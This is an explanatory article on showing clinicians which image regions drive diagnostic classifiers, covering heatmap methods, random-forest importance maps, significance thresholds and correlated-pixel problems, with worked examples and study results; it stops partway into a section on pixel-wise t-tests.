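# Showing Clinicians Which Regions of a Diagnostic Image Drive a Classifier's Decision

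## What a highlighted region on a medical image can mean

A diagnostic image classifier is a program that takes a medical image and returns a label, such as "diseased" or "healthy", usually with a probability. Most classifiers return the label without a reason, so researchers have built tools that extract the parts of the image that seem to drive the decision. Many researchers propose showing those parts to the clinician, typically as a patch of colour over the scan. This suits doctors because they already read images region by region. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia looks at the lungs, and would want to know if the classifier's answer depended on something outside them.

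To a computer, a flat (2D) image is a grid of pixels, each with one or more numbers. On an X-ray, the number reflects how much radiation passed through the body at that point. A retinal photograph has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. In nuclear medicine, the patient receives a radioactive tracer, and a projection image records how many gamma rays reach each spot on a detector. Other diagnostic images are tables of measurements displayed as pictures by giving each value a colour. A retinal thickness map records the thickness of the retina at each point; *Multi-omic spatial effects on high-resolution AI-derived retinal thickness*, an analysis of scans from the UK Biobank health study, uses a grid of 128 by 256 thickness values. Grais, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing wideband absorbance immittance in normal and ears with otitis media*, used an ear test that measures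 how much sound energy the middle ear absorbs at 107 frequencies and 51 air pressures, giving 5,457 pixels per ear.

To build a classifier, developers collect images with known diagnoses and arrange them in what is in effect a table, with one row per patient, one column per pixel, and a last column for the diagnosis. Training means adjusting the program until its output matches that last column. The developers then measure accuracy on test images kept out of training. Grais and colleagues had 672 ears, some normal and some with fluid behind the eardrum. They split the set into ten parts and used each part once as the test set, and their classifiers labelled between 74% and 82% of the ears correctly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a good test score has limits. The test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so a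 flaw in the collection can raise the score. In one dataset they mention, the patient's ID number predicted the diagnosis.

*Random Forests Based Group Importance Scores and Their Statistical Interpretation* sets two goals for such a table of brain scans: to classify future scans well, and to highlight the brain regions most associated with the prognosis. A program that meets one of these goals may not meet the other.

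### Three questions behind one coloured patch

A person looking at a coloured patch on a scan may take it as the answer to any of three questions:

- **The group question:** where do patients and healthy controls differ, on average?
- **The model question:** which parts of the image does this classifier use?
- **The lesion question:** where is the disease in this patient?

The three questions can have different answers for the same image. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on chest X-rays from 1,000 people with pneumonia and 1,000 without. Most of the pneumonia patients were too ill to stand, so technicians X-rayed them in bed with a portable machine, which makes the heart look larger and prints a small marker in the corner of the image. Most of the pneumonia patients also have infection in the lower lungs. Subtracting one group's average image from the other's therefore highlights the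 lower lungs, the edge of the heart and the corner marker. The classifier relies on the marker alone, because it separates the two groups almost perfectly. A new patient, also X-rayed in bed, has a patch of infection in the upper right lung, and the classifier correctly returns "pneumonia". The lower lungs, the heart's edge and the corner answer the group question, the corner alone answers the model question, and the upper right lung answers the lesion question.

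An uncoloured region may still be diseased, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and a classifier can do well with a few of them. Grais and colleagues found that absorbance differed significantly between normal and fluid-filled ears at 4,782 of their 5,457 pixels, or 88%, but the region that drove one of their classifiers covered about 5% of the image. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for Alzheimer's disease that needs only the medial temporal lobe to perform at its best, although the disease also affects other parts of the brain.

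A difference between group averages is also rather weak evidence about any one person. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023) compares retinal layers in people with multiple sclerosis and healthy controls. In one zone, the ganglion cell layer averaged 41.8 micrometres thick in controls and 36.7 in patients (p < 0.001). But the standard deviation among patients was 6.6, so a patient one standard deviation above the patients' mean has a thicker layer than the average control.

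A significance map is used to find where patients and controls differ. It gives each pixel a p-value from a statistical test between the two groups and doesn't involve a classifier. An attribution map scores each pixel or region by its importance to a classifier. Random-forest importance, for example, produces an attribution map by scoring pixels on their use in a large collection of decision trees. A heatmap is an attribution map for one patient's image, usually computed from a neural network and laid over the image in colour. To check whether a highlighted region matches a lesion, the usual reference is an expert's outline of the lesion.

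There are therefore two ways to grade an attribution map. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model computes, whether or not that makes medical sense. Localization is how well the highlighted region overlaps the abnormality that experts have marked. In the invented hospital, a heatmap that highlights the corner marker is faithful because the model relies on the marker, but it localizes poorly. One that highlights the upper right lung matches the experts' marking but misrepresents the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, describes this second kind of heatmap as arguably the greater worry, because it makes medical sense and nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking at it.

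### One map for everyone, or one for each patient

In *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification*, Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2022) distinguish global explanations, which describe the model over all the data, from local explanations, which describe its decision on a single image.

The importance map that Grais and colleagues drew from their random forests is global, meaning that it highlights the same band, roughly 1,000 to 2,670 hertz at pressures near zero, for every ear. The forests mislabelled about one ear in five, and the map is the same for those ears as for the ones they labelled correctly. It therefore cannot explain why one patient's ear was classified as "fluid" and another's as "normal".

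A clinician can still use the highlighted region by checking the patient's own values there. In the tenth of the image where the groups differed most significantly, absorbance averaged 0.59 in normal ears and 0.33 in ears with fluid, so a reading of 0.30 there suggests fluid. But this is the clinician's own diagnosis, and the classifier may have reached its label another way.

A linear model multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds up the results, so the weights form a global map. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that, if the pixels vary independently, pixel i's local contribution to one patient's score is wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ). Even a pixel with a large weight therefore contributes nothing for a patient whose value there is average. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that, for models in general, what matters globally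 may not matter locally, and vice versa.

### Why the pixels have to line up

A pixel-by-pixel method assumes that pixel 2,000 falls on the same body part in everyone. If one patient stood a little to the left, that pixel shows her heart but the next person's lung, and the method can miss a real difference. The problem is worse if patients as a group stand or lie differently from controls, because the comparison then finds differences that are really due to posture.

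The ear test hardly has this problem, since its axes are frequency and pressure. Grais and colleagues only had to resample the pressure readings at even steps. Retinal thickness maps also align well, because the eye has landmarks. The UK Biobank analysis centred each scan on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, and mirrored left eyes to match right ones. *Spatial analysis of thickness changes in ten retinal layers* (Jáñez-Escalada, Jáñez-García and colleagues, 2019) compared 19 people with mild Alzheimer's disease with 24 controls, after correcting the maps for tilt and bringing them into a common frame. Averaged over its whole area, only one of the ten layers was significantly thinner in the patients. A point-by-point comparison found significantly thinner regions in five layers. Most layers had both thin and thick patches, which partly cancelled out in the averages. The sample is small,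 but it shows that aligning maps can reveal thinning that whole-layer averages miss.

Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) note in *MRxaI* that brains appear at consistent positions and sizes in MRI slices, so brain scans also suit the approach. Chest X-rays are harder to align because the positions of the heart and ribs vary with build and breathing. *Detecting drug-resistant tuberculosis in chest radiographs* describes software that matches a patient's X-ray to reference X-rays pixel by pixel, but only to find the outline of the lungs, which requires less precision than aligning every point inside them. Photographs of skin lesions offer little basis for alignment because a mole has no fixed parts to match.

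Heatmaps from neural networks don't require images to be aligned with one another, because software computes each heatmap from a single image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, observe that these networks have no explicit mechanism for matching the parts of an object across pictures, although their test on five dog photographs suggested that some matching of eyes and noses happens implicitly. However, averaging heatmaps across many patients only makes sense if the images are aligned.

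### How four common heatmaps work

**Occlusion** is the easiest method to picture. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. A drop in probability indicated that the covered part mattered. In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it changed the network's top answer to "tennis ball". Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues list the drawbacks. The map depends on the size of the square, and the method can miss evidence that appears in several places one square cannot cover at once, as when disease in either lung would be enough for the diagnosis. A grey square on an X-ray is also unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may drop because the square is unfamiliar rather than because of what it covers.

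**Grad-CAM** needs access to the internals of a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters over the image in successive layers. Each filter produces a feature map, a small grid showing where its pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps Aₖ of the last such layer and compute the gradient of the class score y with respect to each cell, which measures how much the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over a feature map gives its weight, αₖ. The heatmap is max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ), a weighted sum with negative values set to zero, so it leaves out evidence against the class. In the networks they used, this grid is 14 by 14. Software then stretches it to the size of the image, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Blake and colleagues cite a brain MRI network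 whose final grid was only 3 by 3, too coarse to be clinically useful. The stretching also gives Grad-CAM patches smooth edges, which make the method look more precise than it is.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness separately from localization, using occlusion maps as the reference. Across 2,510 everyday photographs, Grad-CAM maps agreed only weakly with the occlusion maps, with a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, was 0.168.

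**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the image with random sets of superpixels greyed out, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels were visible. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The superpixels with the largest positive weights become the highlighted region; in one example, Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten. LIME works with any classifier because it needs only inputs and outputs. It fails where a linear model approximates the classifier poorly, and for some decisions, highlighting superpixels cannot explain why the classifier made them. For example, the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A disease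 that slightly brightens the entire scan would pose the same difficulty.

**SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payout fairly among players who contributed jointly. Here the players are superpixels and the payout is the model's output. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability of pneumonia with both lungs hidden, 50% with only the left lung visible, 30% with only the right, and 90% with both. Revealing the left lung adds 40 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 50. The right lung adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30. The base of 10 plus 50 plus 30 gives back the 90. With M superpixels the general formula is

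φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of superpixels that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only S is visible. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scoring meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof takes as given some way of "hiding" a superpixel, and for an image that choice is debatable. Cost is the other trouble. Fifty superpixels make more than a quadrillion sets, so in practice software samples them, often on the assumption that features are independent, which neighbouring bits of lung are not.

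Because the four methods define importance differently, they can highlight different regions for the same image and model. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns radiologists against choosing the map that fits their clinical intuition when the maps differ.

### The claim about clinicians

The argument for showing doctors the highlighted region is that it helps them judge the classifier's advice. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts flu. LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and the doctor can then use their knowledge of flu to decide whether to trust the prediction. Grais and colleagues write that the regions they highlight could help clinicians decide whether an ear is normal. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, explanations enable "calibrated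 trust". The hoped-for behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

In the invented hospital, a faithful heatmap over the corner marker would give the radiologist a strong reason to distrust the classifier, but if she rejected its advice for that reason alone, she would be rejecting a correct diagnosis. For another patient, the classifier might be wrong while the heatmap highlights the lung, which would make her more likely to accept the error.

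In an early experiment on trust, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers heatmaps from two networks, one known to be more accurate, and asked which seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. The more accurate network scored 1.27 with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The workers were lay people looking at everyday objects, and the experimenters used only images that both networks had labelled correctly, so the study did not test whether heatmaps help people catch mistakes.

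## How random-forest importance is turned into an image map

Grais and colleagues made their ear-test map with a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001, and researchers still use it on medical images because it works on tables with far more pixels than patients. Training a forest also yields an importance score for every pixel with almost no extra computation. To draw those scores as an image, the software needs only a record of which pixel each column of the table came from.

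### From aligned images to a forest

A hypothetical dataset contains 200 aligned retinal thickness maps, 100 from patients and 100 from healthy controls, each 100 by 100 pixels. Software flattens each map row by row into one line of a table with 10,000 columns, so column 3,450 always holds the value of the 50th pixel in the map's 35th row. Researchers who want fewer columns average the pixels within each anatomical region and give each region one column.

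A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single column. At the top node, the software picks a random subset of the F pixel columns, commonly √F, which here means 100 out of 10,000. For each of these pixels it tries different thresholds ("is the retina here thinner than 280 micrometres?") and keeps the pixel and threshold that best separate patients from controls. People who pass the test go down one branch and everyone else goes down the other. The software then repeats the search in each branch with a new random subset of pixels, and stops when a branch holds too few people or contains nearly all patients or nearly all controls. A new image goes through the tests until it reaches an end point, or leaf, where it gets the label of the training images that ended up there. The forest combines the predictions of all its trees.

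The usual measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of patients among the people at a node. It is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 when everyone has the same diagnosis. The improvement from a test, G, is the impurity before the split minus the size-weighted average impurity of the two branches. If a test on our 200 people sends 80 patients and 20 controls to the left and the rest to the right, each branch has an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so G is 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18.

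Each tree trains on its own random sample of the people, which keeps the trees from being nearly identical. The people outside a tree's sample, called its out-of-bag cases, serve as test cases for that tree.

### Three ways to score a pixel

Konukoglu and Ganz (2014), in *Approximate False Positive Rate Control in Selection Frequency for Random Forest*, define the three standard importance measures. The simplest is selection frequency, the number of nodes in the whole forest at which the software chose pixel f:

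I_SF(f) = Σ over trees Σ over nodes 1(f = f\*)

Here f\* is the pixel chosen at a node, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Gini importance adds up the improvements instead of counting the choices:

I_GI(f) = Σ over trees Σ over nodes 1(f = f\*) × G

Most software also multiplies each G by the share of people who reach the node, so a test near the top of a tree counts for more than one that splits the last six people in a branch. Permutation importance works on the finished forest. The software shuffles column f, so that each person gets somebody else's value at that pixel, and measures how much worse the forest does on its out-of-bag cases:

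I_PI(f) = (error after shuffling f) − (error before)

Shuffling a pixel's values across images breaks the link between the pixel and the diagnosis but leaves the spread of values unchanged. If shuffling raises the error from 20% to 23%, the pixel's importance score is 3 percentage points.

Konukoglu and Ganz cite earlier comparisons in which the three measures ranked features in much the same order. They find this unsurprising, since a pixel has to be selected to split nodes to score on any of them. All three also favour features with many possible values. This bias hardly matters when every feature is a thickness in micrometres, but it would if the table also included sex.

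The last step is to assign each score to the pixel its column came from and colour the grid by score. *Machine learning for transient discovery in Pan-STARRS1 difference imaging* (2015) gives a simple example from astronomy, in which a forest sorted small telescope images of 400 pixels into real new objects and false alarms. The scores add up to 1, so if all pixels scored equally, each would get 1/400, or 0.0025. The highest scores were in the centre of the image, as the researchers expected.

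A map like this doesn't show the direction of an effect. A red patch on a retinal map could mean that the disease thins the retina there, that it thickens it, or that both extremes are suspicious. To interpret the patch clinically, a doctor also needs the average values for patients and controls.

### What a forest finds that separate tests miss

A forest can use pixels in combination, unlike a test that examines one pixel at a time. Langs, Menze and colleagues studied this in *Detecting stable distributed patterns of brain activation using Gini contrast* (2010), using functional MRI, which records brain activity in voxels, the 3D version of pixels. Participants looked at pictures from several categories, and the researchers asked which voxels carried information about the category. Gini importance picked out regions that the standard single-voxel tests (the t-test and the F-test) had missed,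 and adding those regions made it easier to tell from brain activity which category a person was looking at. The selected patterns were also more stable from run to run than those from an older method that repeatedly discards the least useful voxels.

NA-MIC's *Gini contrast for multivariate activation detection*, the project's web page, reports mutual information for one pair of regions. Mutual information measures how much knowing a region's activity reduces the uncertainty about whether the person is looking at a face. The two regions had 0.11 and 0.054 separately and 0.213 together, about 30% more than their sum of 0.164, so some of the information was only in the combination. This is good evidence that such surpluses exist, but the researchers picked the pair as an illustration, so we can't infer much from it about how common they are.

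Trees can pick up combinations of features because each lower node splits only the people who took a particular branch above it. A retinal layer 35 micrometres thick might be normal in someone whose whole retina is thin and abnormal in someone whose retina is thick. A tree that first splits people by total thickness can then make good use of the layer's thickness. But the software chooses each split only for its immediate benefit, so it can easily miss a pair of pixels when neither helps by itself. Because forests can use combinations, they can also give a high score to a suppressor, a pixel that improves prediction but has no link of its own to the diagnosis.

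### Where to draw the line

Every pixel gets a score, and some would rank highest even if the diagnoses had been assigned at random. A map therefore needs a cut-off, and Konukoglu and Ganz write that researchers had mostly chosen theirs by rule of thumb. Breiman and Adele Cutler had proposed a significance test for permutation importance, but its z-scores grow with the square root of the number of trees, so an analyst could make a pixel "significant" by adding trees to the forest.

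A sounder approach is to shuffle the diagnoses among the patients, train a new forest, record each pixel's importance score, and repeat this a few hundred times. A pixel's p-value is the share of these shuffled forests in which it scored higher than in the original forest. This is slow. For 250 simulated patients with 5,000 features each, 250 rounds took Konukoglu and Ganz 22 hours.

They therefore derived a shortcut for selection frequency that takes about a second. Suppose that no pixel has any link to the diagnosis. Each node considers Fₙ of the F pixels, so a given pixel has a chance of Fₙ/F of being in the running. If the pixels in the running are all equally useless, each wins with probability 1/Fₙ. Multiplying the two gives 1/F, whatever the size of the handful. A forest of T trees with K splitting nodes each gives the pixel TK chances to win, so the number of wins, k, follows a binomial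 distribution, like the number of sixes in a series of dice throws:

P(k) = [ (TK)! / (k! (TK − k)!) ] × (1/F)ᵏ × (1 − 1/F)^(TK − k)

The cut-off κ is the smallest number for which the probability of more than κ wins is no higher than the false-positive rate the researcher will accept. Multiplying that probability by F gives the expected number of false-positive pixels on the map.

A forest of 1,000 trees with 30 nodes each has 30,000 nodes, so in a 10,000-pixel image an irrelevant pixel should be chosen to split 3 nodes on average. About 119 of 10,000 irrelevant pixels would be chosen 8 or more times by chance, so 8 selections are weak evidence that a pixel matters. The probability that an irrelevant pixel is chosen more than 10 times is about 0.0003, so requiring more than 10 selections leaves about 3 false-positive pixels in the whole image.

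The weak point is the assumption that all irrelevant pixels have the same chance of being chosen to split a node. This is nearly true when there are many more people than pixels, but medical imaging studies usually have many more pixels than people. With 10,000 irrelevant pixels and 100 people, a few pixels will differ between patients and controls by chance. Every tree is trained on data from the same 100 people, so those pixels keep being chosen, and growing more trees adds to the false positives. Relevant pixels, however, make the cut-off stricter than it needs to be, because they are chosen at some of the nodes and so reduce the irrelevant pixels' chance to below 1/F.

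Both effects appeared in the simulations. When no feature was relevant and the target rate was 1%, the actual false-positive rate with 100 simulated patients was 0.7% for 500 features, 1.3% for 2,000 and 1.5% for 5,000. When 2% of the features were relevant, the rate never exceeded 0.6%. The table shows how many relevant features each method missed in the second case, also with a 1% target.

| Patients | Features | Missed by the binomial cut-off | Missed by shuffling diagnoses |
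|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 69% | 75% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 21% | 31% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 19% | 28% |
| 250 | 500 | 43% | 50% |
| 250 | 2,000 | 4% | 6% |
| 250 | 5,000 | 1% | 3% |

The shortcut did slightly better than the slow method throughout. The poor results for 500 features probably have to do with forest size, since Konukoglu and Ganz grew one tree for every ten features and so had only 50 trees in that case. In other simulations, they found that adding trees recovers more of the relevant features but also produces more false positives.

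Those features were independent of one another, unlike pixels. For a more realistic test, Konukoglu and Ganz measured the thickness of the cortex at 10,242 points in brain scans from 315 people and generated artificial thickness maps with the same correlations. They then thinned one area of cortex in the simulated patients. When the target false-positive rate was 1%, the actual rate stayed near it as long as there was a thinned area. When the target was 0.1%, the actual rate was too high unless the thinned area covered at least 1% of the cortex. Larger areas also led to more misses, because the points inside them competed for the same nodes. A widespread disease may therefore look patchier on the resulting map than it is.

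### Finding all the relevant pixels

A forest can classify well while ignoring many pixels that are linked to the disease. *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2011) distinguishes two feature-selection tasks. The "minimal optimal" task, which suits the design of a cheap blood test, is to find a small set of features that predicts as well as possible. The "all relevant" task is to find every feature that carries information, including redundant ones. A doctor who takes an uncoloured region to be healthy is assuming that the all relevant task has been solved.

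Kursa and Rudnicki's program for the all-relevant task is called Boruta. It copies each pixel's column in the table, shuffles the values in each copy, and grows a forest on the real and shuffled columns together. As *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016) describes the procedure, a real pixel scores a "hit" when its importance exceeds that of every shuffled copy. Boruta then reshuffles the copies and repeats the test. It confirms a pixel if its hit rate is significantly above one half, and rejects and removes it if the rate is significantly below. *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests* (2023) calls anything still undecided when the rounds run out "tentative".

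This is a demanding standard for an image, because an irrelevant pixel has very little chance of beating the best of 10,000 copies, let alone more than half of the time. Boruta also tightens its significance level to account for the number of pixels tested. With 10,000 pixels and an overall level of 5%, a pixel would need at least 18 hits in a row to be confirmed, assuming a one-sided test. The advantage is that Boruta doesn't rely on the equal-chance assumption. The copies come from the same few patients as the real pixels, so some of them also match the diagnosis by chance, which raises the importance score a real pixel has to beat.

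Kursa and Rudnicki tested Boruta on artificial datasets of 30 sizes, with 125 to 2,000 cases and 125 to 4,000 features, ten of which were always relevant. It found all ten in 20 of the 30. The combined score for misses and false positives, where 1 is perfect, reached 0.93 at best, so there were some mistakes even on easy data. With 125 cases and 2,000 features, taking the ten top-ranked features scored 0.47, even though this method was given the number of relevant features. Medical image datasets tend to be similarly difficult, with few patients and thousands of pixels.

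Another approach to the all-relevant task is the knock-out strategy that Konukoglu, Ganz and colleagues (2013) describe in *On Feature Relevance in Image-based Prediction Models*. They train a variant of a random forest, record the pixels with the highest selection frequency, delete them from every image and train again. They repeat this over many rounds, each time checking whether the forest still predicts better than chance on unseen images.

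They first tried it on flat artificial images of 5,929 pixels, in which only one patch of 7 by 7 pixels was related to the number the forest had to predict. Deleting the top 1% of pixels in each round removed the whole patch within a few rounds, after which the predictions were no better than chance. They then used brain scans from 180 people with Alzheimer's disease and 180 controls, with cortical thickness measured at 10,242 points, and deleted 3% of the points per round. The predictions remained significantly better than chance until 66% of the points were gone. In another experiment, the forest could still predict people's age after 96% of the brain measurements were deleted.

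A map of the top 3% would therefore have left out a lot of cortex that carries some information about Alzheimer's disease. The error rose fastest after the first removal, though, so the most useful points were on that first map. The removed points can't all be assumed to be diseased, because the procedure deletes a fixed share each round whether or not all of it is relevant. In the artificial images, 1% is 59 pixels and the patch has 49, so the first round removed at least ten irrelevant pixels.

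*Relevant feature set estimation with a knock-out strategy and random forests* (Ganz, Greve and colleagues, 2015) developed the idea into a full method for comparing groups. On artificial data, the method outperformed separate tests at each point when the effect of the disease was weak. On the Alzheimer's database, it gave more reproducible results than those tests and found regions they had missed.

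### The trouble with neighbouring pixels

Neighbouring pixels often have nearly identical values, which distorts all three importance measures. Suppose pixels A and B are identical in everyone, and either one separates patients from controls perfectly. Of 1,000 trees, 400 use A, 400 use B, and 200 use weaker pixels. For any one person, more than half of those 200 are right. Shuffling A makes at most 400 votes wrong. The 400 votes from B and at least 101 from the weaker trees still form a majority, so the error does not rise and A gets a permutation importance of zero. B gets zero for the same reason. The map would leave both pixels blank, although 800 of the 1,000 trees use them.

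Selection frequency and Gini importance don't vanish like this, but identical pixels split them. A and B are each chosen in 400 trees here, and ten identical pixels would each be chosen in about 80. *Neural network fast-classifies biological images using features selected after their random-forests-importance* (2020) reports signs of this splitting in microscope images. When the researchers cut their 1,025 grouped image features down to 12 groups, the importance of the remaining groups rose. A large uniform lesion can look paler on the map than a small isolated spot that carries less information, because the lesion's importance is divided among more pixels.

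The obvious remedy is to shuffle neighbouring pixels together. If each person's values for A and B are both replaced with those of the same other person, about half of the people get values from the wrong group, and the error rises to around 50%. Plagwitz, Brenner and colleagues (2022), in *Supporting AI-Explainability by Analyzing Feature Subsets in a Machine Learning Model*, call this grouped permutation importance. They advise against adding up single-pixel scores because a sum favours regions with many pixels, while an average penalizes them.

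Researchers tested region shuffling on brain scans from 403 people, using a standard atlas to define the regions and a support vector classifier rather than a random forest. The classifier was 82% accurate for signs of dementia, 87% for being over 50, and 72% for sex. Shuffling the hippocampus or the putamen, two structures deep in the brain, made the dementia predictions worse but not the age or sex predictions. That result is more useful to a doctor than a score for one voxel. The drawback is lower resolution, since a small lesion inside a large region highlights either the whole region or nothing.

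Other researchers have grouped features at different stages of the process. *Random Forests Based Group Importance Scores and Their Statistical Interpretation* derives a score for each brain region from the forest's scores for single voxels, then uses permutations to decide which regions are relevant. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026), a non-medical study, uses a version of Boruta that shuffles whole blocks of features, and in an image a block could be a region. *Use and misuse of random forest variable importance metrics in medicine*, a study of stroke prediction, replaced groups of features with artificial stand-ins and grew a new forest each time. Unlike shuffling, which shows only whether the existing forest uses a group, regrowing shows whether the model can predict well without it.

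Correlation can also make permutation importance too high. Shuffling a single pixel may put a thick value in the middle of a thin patch, a pattern not found in real retinas. The forest never trained on anything similar, so its prediction there is not much better than a guess, which raises the error. Whether a score is too high or too low depends on what it is meant to measure. In the example of A and B, zero is too low as a measure of A's link with the diagnosis, but correct as a measure of what A adds once B is known. When the copies are imperfect, the score is usually higher than what A adds.

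Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a test for this inflation. For each case, the test finds the training cases that share a leaf with that case in each tree and measures the average distance to them. If shuffling a feature produces unrealistic cases, that distance grows. Since shuffling any feature increases the distance a little, the test includes a column of pure noise as a baseline and calculates a p-value for the difference between the feature and the noise. A low p-value means the permutation score is unreliable.

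In simulations with 500 cases and eight features, two of them correlated at 0.75, the test gave the correlated features p-values of about 0.0001 and the independent features a median p-value above 0.5. The inflation can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In another simulation, with six features in two correlated blocks and two independent features, permutation importance ranked the independent features last, while a slower method that shuffles values only between otherwise similar cases ranked them first.

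TRIP fails on image data because in high dimensions all cases are far apart, so the distances stop being informative. Foote and Krizanc found that the test weakened as the number of features rose from 10 to 250, with 50 to 150 cases, and a map of 10,000 pixels has far more features than that. They propose compressing correlated features into a few components, each made from a small set of the originals, and then running the forest and the test on those components. For an image, this again means scoring regions, because pixel-level permutation scores are the hardest to check.

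### Uses on clinical images

Published clinical uses mostly score regions or measurements. In *Sex-related difference in the retinal structure of young adults*, Farias, Salomão and colleagues (2023) used retinal scans from 26 men and 38 women with healthy eyes. Their software divided the macula, the central part of the retina, into nine fields and calculated the average thickness of each. They trained a random forest to tell men from women and coloured the fields by importance. Using total retinal thickness, the forest was right 94% of the time on test data. Men had significantly thicker retinas in all nine fields, so a map of statistical significance would have marked the entire area, whereas the forest's scores also rank the fields by how useful they were for telling the sexes apart.

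The accuracy figure may be too high because Farias and colleagues resampled their data 200 times before dividing it into training and test sets, which could have put values from the same person in both. Their task was also not a diagnosis, so the study illustrates how to draw such a map but provides no evidence on whether one helps a doctor.

*Artificial intelligence analysis of OCT biomarkers to predict visual outcomes following vitrectomy* is about predicting which patients will see better a year after surgery to remove a thin membrane from the retina. The researchers first dropped measurements that were highly correlated with others, which avoids some of the problem of near-duplicate measurements, and trained a forest on the thickness of the remaining five layers or layer groups. The "most influential" one had an importance of 0.216 and the least influential 0.185, where equal importance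 would have given each 0.20. A colour scale running from the lowest score to the highest would show the highest-scoring one in bright red and the lowest-scoring one in dark blue, even though the difference could well be noise. The forest's accuracy was 62%, so even a clear ranking would have described a rather poor classifier.

Importance can also rank visible signs. Rothe, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Fluorescence optical imaging feature selection with machine learning for differential diagnosis*, used images of the hands of 605 patients, in which an injected dye shows inflammation. A human reader noted which of 20 signs, such as spots in the nail bed, were present in each of three phases of the examination, giving 60 features per patient. The researchers then combined Gini-type and permutation importance from boosted trees, a relative of the random forest that grows each tree to correct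 the previous ones, with two other rankings. Five features were enough to tell rheumatoid arthritis from osteoarthritis with high accuracy. This gives doctors a short list of things to check in the next patient. The images don't need to be aligned, because the reader finds the signs wherever they appear, but the method can't discover a sign that isn't among the original 20.

Each of these rankings is the same for every patient. Researchers who want a map for one person can run SHAP on the forest, and *Analyzing Retinal Vessel Morphology in MS Using Interpretable AI* mentions a study that did this for forests and other models trained on 64 retinal thickness points. In *A Hybrid Framework for Blood Vessel Morphology Classification*, Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead turned forest importance into a risk index for twisted neck arteries, based on measurements from 379 artery segments. Importance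 scores don't show whether a high value of a measurement is good or bad, so an index of this kind needs another source for that information.

### If the deployed classifier is not the forest

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network for diagnosis but shows its doctors an importance map from a random forest trained on the same images. The map shows which regions gave the forest information about the disease. That helps with the group question, but it is weak evidence about which regions the network uses.

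In the invented hospital of the previous section, the network relied only on the marker in the corner of the X-ray. A random forest trained on the same images would probably use more of the image. Each node considers only a random handful of pixels, and when none of these belongs to the small marker, the node has to split on a pixel elsewhere, such as in the lower lungs or at the edge of the heart. The forest's map would therefore highlight the lungs as well as the marker. A radiologist who took it for a map of the network would think that the network relied on the lungs too.

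The link is closer when developers use the forest to choose the network's inputs, as in the microscopy study with 1,025 features. The forest's ranking then limits which features the network can use, but the network may weigh those features quite differently than the forest does.

*Efficient Interpretation of Deep Learning Models Using Graph Structure* (2018) uses a forest as a "reality check" on a network trained to detect signs of autism in brain scans. The forest received one summary number for each of 116 brain regions, while the network worked from the scans. If both rank a region as important, that suggests the region differs between people with and without autism, but it doesn't show that the network uses the region. To test that, the researchers corrupted the regions their own method had ranked highest for the network, and its test accuracy fell by 71 percentage points.

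Developers can do something similar with permutation importance, which needs only a classifier's predictions and so can be computed on the deployed system. Plagwitz and colleagues point out that it works even for deep neural networks, but they exclude convolutional networks from their grouped version because these networks do not extract features separately from each part of the input.

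## How pixels are tested for differences between patients and controls

Unlike random-forest importance, which depends on a classifier, a significance map directly shows which pixels differ between patients and controls. Brain researchers have long made such maps by running a separate statistical test at every pixel.

### The test at one pixel

Take the 200 retinal thickness maps from the previous section, 100 from patients and 100 from controls, each with 10,000 pixels. At one pixel, the two-sample t-test divides the difference between the group averages by the amount that difference would typically vary by chance:

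t = (m₁ − m₂) / ( s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

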